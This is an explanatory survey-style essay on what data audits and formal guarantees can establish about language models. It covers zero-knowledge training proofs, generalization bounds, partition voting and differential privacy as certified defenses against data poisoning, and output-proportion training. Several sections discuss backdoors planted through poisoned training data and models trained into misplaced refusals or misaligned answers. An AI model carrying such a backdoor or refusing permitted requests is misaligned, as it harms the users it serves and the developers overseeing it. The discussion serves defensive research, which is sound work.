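Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs, could let a developer undergo an audit without sharing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later ask for other calculations on either one, which could include a count of the refusals in each topic.

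The obstacle is the time these proofs take. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and current language models are far larger.

Small-scale fine-tuning may be more practical to verify. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for LoRA that proves the training steps and compliance with declared quotas on the data. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. The quotas depend on labels attached to the data, and the proof can't show that the labels are right.

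Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to a fixed model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to fit them. The developer then proves how the model scored. For the main operations in a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds. The proof gives no information about the training data.

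## What can be guaranteed about the trained model

The available mathematics gives guarantees about a model's average error, how much a few examples can change the model, and proportions in what the model writes. It doesn't give the guarantee a developer would like about the model's next answer, even if the dataset passes its audit because every example is correct, the refusal ratio is right, and every listed topic has enough prompts.

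### Average error on new prompts

A generalization bound limits a model's error on new prompts, given its error on the training prompts. In a textbook version, the developer lists |H| candidate models before seeing any data, and training picks one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model training picks:

error on new prompts ≤ error on training prompts + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

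The bound assumes that the n training prompts are independent random draws, that new prompts come from the same distribution, and that the same standard decides which answers are errors. Most SFT data doesn't meet the first two assumptions, because developers choose prompts deliberately. Under the third, a model trained on misplaced refusals can have zero error, because the dataset counts those refusals as correct.

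Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is usually too loose to use. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each is one of 2^(16 billion) candidates, so ln |H| is about 11 billion. With 2.27 million examples, as in Olmo 3's SFT set, the square root is about 49. This limits the error rate to 4,900%, which rules out nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. To reduce the square root to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, the developer would need a set of candidates small enough that about 8 kilobytes could identify any one of them.

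Researchers therefore look for shorter descriptions of trained models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the resulting bounds for large language models apply to compressed versions, such as a 2-bit copy of LLaMA 2, and may not hold for the originals. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead counts the internal features that a model uses. Its bound on GPT-2 Small's loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. This bound guarantees that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of at least 1 in 29,000, while the measured figure is about 1 in 165.

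A fresh test set gives a much tighter guarantee. The model is fixed before anyone draws the test prompts, so |H| = 1. With 10,000 random prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. This guarantee comes from testing the model, so it would be equally strong if the training data had met no specification.

### How much an average can hide

Let e be the overall error rate and s the share of prompts in some slice. Errors on the slice are part of the total, so s times the slice's error rate can't exceed e. Therefore:

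error on the slice ≤ min(1, e/s)

| Overall error | Slice's share of prompts | Largest possible error on the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

A model that answers 99% of prompts correctly can still be wrong on every prompt in a category that makes up 1% of the total. This happens only if all its errors fall in that category, but real errors do cluster. Tulu 3's false denials were concentrated in questions about who invented what, and GPT-4o's misaligned answers after the recipe training were concentrated in questions about the sea.

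Suppose the invention questions make up 0.03% of prompts and the developer wants at most 5% error on them. To guarantee this through overall error alone, the developer would need overall error of at most 0.0015%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 random test prompts without a mistake. Testing invention questions directly would take only 59 without a mistake. Multicalibration also protects slices, but again only those on a list.

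The same reasoning covers changes in how common each kind of prompt is. If no kind of prompt is more than M times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most M · e. In the toy dataset, 70% of prompts are harmless, while in real use 99.9% might be. If the mix within each class stays the same, M is 1.43, so a 1% error rate in the test could rise to at most 1.43% in use. If users ask about a topic that the test omits, M is infinite and this reasoning gives no bound.

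### Prompts unlike the training data

Bounds for a changed distribution exist, but they need further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a well-known one by Ben-David and collaborators, which is the sum of the error on the original distribution, a measure of how different the two distributions are, and the error of the best single model for both. A developer can't calculate the last term without correct answers for the new prompts.

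Without such assumptions, no guarantee is possible. Suppose two developers use the toy dataset that has no questions about medicines. One wants the model to answer questions about painkiller doses, and the other wants it to refuse them all. The 1,000 examples are correct for both developers, so training gives both the same model. Whatever that model does with a question about painkiller doses is wrong for exactly one of them. Its error rates on these questions for the two developers therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of the rates is 50% or more.

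*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem showing that a learner given correct answers only for the original distribution can fail on a new one. This can happen even if the correct answer to each input stays the same and some available model would do well on both distributions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also describes one response, in which the learning algorithm receives unlabeled examples of the new inputs and must either produce a model with low error or reject the inputs as too different from the training data. For a chat model, this would at least produce a warning about topics the data doesn't cover. Pretrained models often handle topics missing from their fine-tuning data, but the evidence for that is experimental.

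### Voting across separate parts of the data

Other methods limit how much a few bad examples can change a model, whatever those examples contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this with a vote:

1. A fixed calculation on each example's content assigns it to one of k parts. Adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
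3. All k models answer each new input, and the most common answer wins.

Suppose 100 models vote on whether to refuse a prompt, and refusal wins by 80 to 20. Inserting or removing a training example affects only one model, so it can switch at most one vote from refusing to answering. Refusal therefore still wins by at least 51 to 49 after any 29 insertions or removals, but a thirtieth could produce a tie, which might go the other way. Editing an example counts as one removal and one insertion, so refusal is guaranteed to win after up to 14 edits.

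Unlike a generalization bound, this guarantee applies to a single answer and doesn't assume anything about where the prompt came from. But it guarantees only that the answer would stay the same, not that it is correct, so a unanimous wrong answer gets the strongest guarantee.

Splitting the data into more parts allows stronger guarantees, since k models can withstand at most about k/2 changes, but each model is weaker because it sees less of the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi got 70% accuracy with 50 parts, 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000.

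A vote would need at least 501 models to withstand the 250 malicious documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, even if all the models would otherwise agree. Splitting Olmo 3's 6 trillion pretraining tokens among them would leave about 12 billion for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, that is enough for a model of about 600 million parameters rather than 7 billion. Every answer would also require running all 501 models.

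*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning to answer correctly takes at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n bad ones. If this is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that each voting model learns as efficiently as possible.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to language models by splitting only the fine-tuning data. They divided 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. But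 an answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require more hardware.

Free text is harder to protect because changing one token can change all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker split a preference dataset into 20 parts and measured how many tokens at the start of each response the vote protected from any change. With the basic method and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average was 6.1 tokens against one changed example and 0.5 against nine. A narrower guarantee, that an attacker couldn't make the model produce a particular harmful response, held for about 21 and 9 tokens, respectively.

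Voting worked much better against actual attacks than these guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, attacks succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote. However, all the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could affect all of them.

### Differential privacy

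Differential privacy limits the effect of each example by adding randomness to training. The usual method for neural networks caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, and Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that it also limits attackers. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models:

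P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

S could be all the models that answer some harmful prompt. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Changing k examples applies the inequality k times, so the factor becomes exp(kε). The table shows how likely an outcome could become if its probability was 0.1% with clean data.

| Changed examples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
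|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.27% | no limit |
| 50 | 15% | no limit |
| 70 | no limit | no limit |

To keep 250 changed examples from raising any probability more than tenfold, ε would have to be about 0.009.

The values of ε used in practice are much larger. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is 2, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a longer document counts as two or more changes. The model is weaker than an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. It scored 11% against 40% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and 52% against 71% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Sinha and colleagues consider it as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

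VaultGemma's guarantee also includes a small allowance δ, here at most 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰, which is added to the right-hand side of the inequality. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the formula for how the allowance grows with k changes:

δ · (exp(kε) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1)

With VaultGemma's figures, the bound is 0.46 for 12 changed sequences and 3.4 for 13. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so for 13 or more sequences the bound rules nothing out, however unlikely the outcome was originally. This is a limit of the proof and doesn't mean that 13 sequences could plant a backdoor. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks fell short of what the theory allowed. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) cites tighter ways to analyze groups of changes, though its own guarantees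 are for classifiers rather than models that write text.

Differential privacy also lowers accuracy when it is applied only to fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 80% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 48% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

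Both voting and differential privacy limit the influence of good examples as much as bad ones. If no 250 examples can noticeably change a model, it can't learn a rare exception from 250 examples, and the 120 examples of secure code that repaired Wang and colleagues' misaligned model would have had little effect. A developer who relies on small, carefully written datasets to fix particular slices needs a few examples to have a large influence.

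### Training the outputs toward a proportion

A developer can set a proportion for the model's outputs directly, instead of setting it in the data and hoping that the model reproduces it. Khalifa and colleagues do this with their biographies. Their ideal distribution multiplies the weight of every text about a woman by about 12.5 and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. They find this factor by sampling many texts from the original model and adjusting the texts' weights until the weighted average meets the target. Because this defines the ideal distribution but doesn't produce a model that can generate text from it, they then train a copy of the original model on sampled texts. They weight each text by its probability under the ideal distribution divided by its probability under the model that generated it. As the copy improves, they sample from it instead of the original.

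About 36% of the trained model's biographies were about women, short of the 50% target. When every biography was also required to be about a scientist, 75% were, up from 1%, and 29% were about women. So training missed the requirement that applied to every text as well as the one that applied to the proportion.

*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) replaces the strict requirement with a penalty. Training minimizes the squared distance from the target plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model. The method was tested on children's stories written by the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Before this training, only 18% of the lawyers in the stories were women. The method reduced gender imbalance across professions more than threefold relative to Khalifa and colleagues' method, but the model also moved further from the original.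 Among six professions left out of the training, the balance improved for four and worsened for two.

Rare outputs are difficult for these methods because training depends on sampling them. Smith and colleagues ran a simulation in which they tried to halve the probability of a rare event. Training removed 80% to 90% of the error when the event had a probability of 1%, but only about half when it was 0.1%. Each training batch had 100 samples, so most batches contained no example of the rarer event. A developer trying to reduce a harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 samples would have the same problem more severely.

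Results also depend on the length of the output. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting an even gender split for each of a set of British occupations. In one task the model produced a gender directly, and in the other it wrote a story about a day in the person's life. The paper's method trains the model to draw a special token with the right probabilities and then write a response that matches it. The table shows the average distance from a 50/50 split, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

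| Training | Gender produced directly | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 36 |
| SFT on balanced answers | 5 | 36 |
| Direct preference optimization | 50 | 35 |
| Special token | 8 | 36 |

SFT on balanced data came close to the target when the model only had to produce a gender, as expected from the cross-entropy argument. Direct preference optimization made the model choose the same gender every time for each occupation. None of the methods noticeably changed the stories. Jiang and colleagues think the model's existing associations are harder to override in stories.

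### What remains open for a single answer

Even if a model met its output target exactly, each answer would still be uncertain. This does not matter when the target is for half the stories about lawyers to have a female lead, because either gender is acceptable in any one story. It can matter for refusals, because each prompt may have a right response. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time still answers it about 1,000 times if people send it a million times.

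A developer can guarantee a property of every answer users see by checking answers first, discarding any that fail, and generating new ones. If the check is exact, as with a word limit, this works regardless of the training data. If 80% of answers pass, the model needs 1.25 attempts on average.

No exact check exists for harm. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful and a classifier catches 90% of those without flagging any good ones, about 0.1% of the answers that reach users are still harmful. That figure is an average across topics, so if one topic accounts for 0.1% of those answers, every answer on that topic could be harmful.
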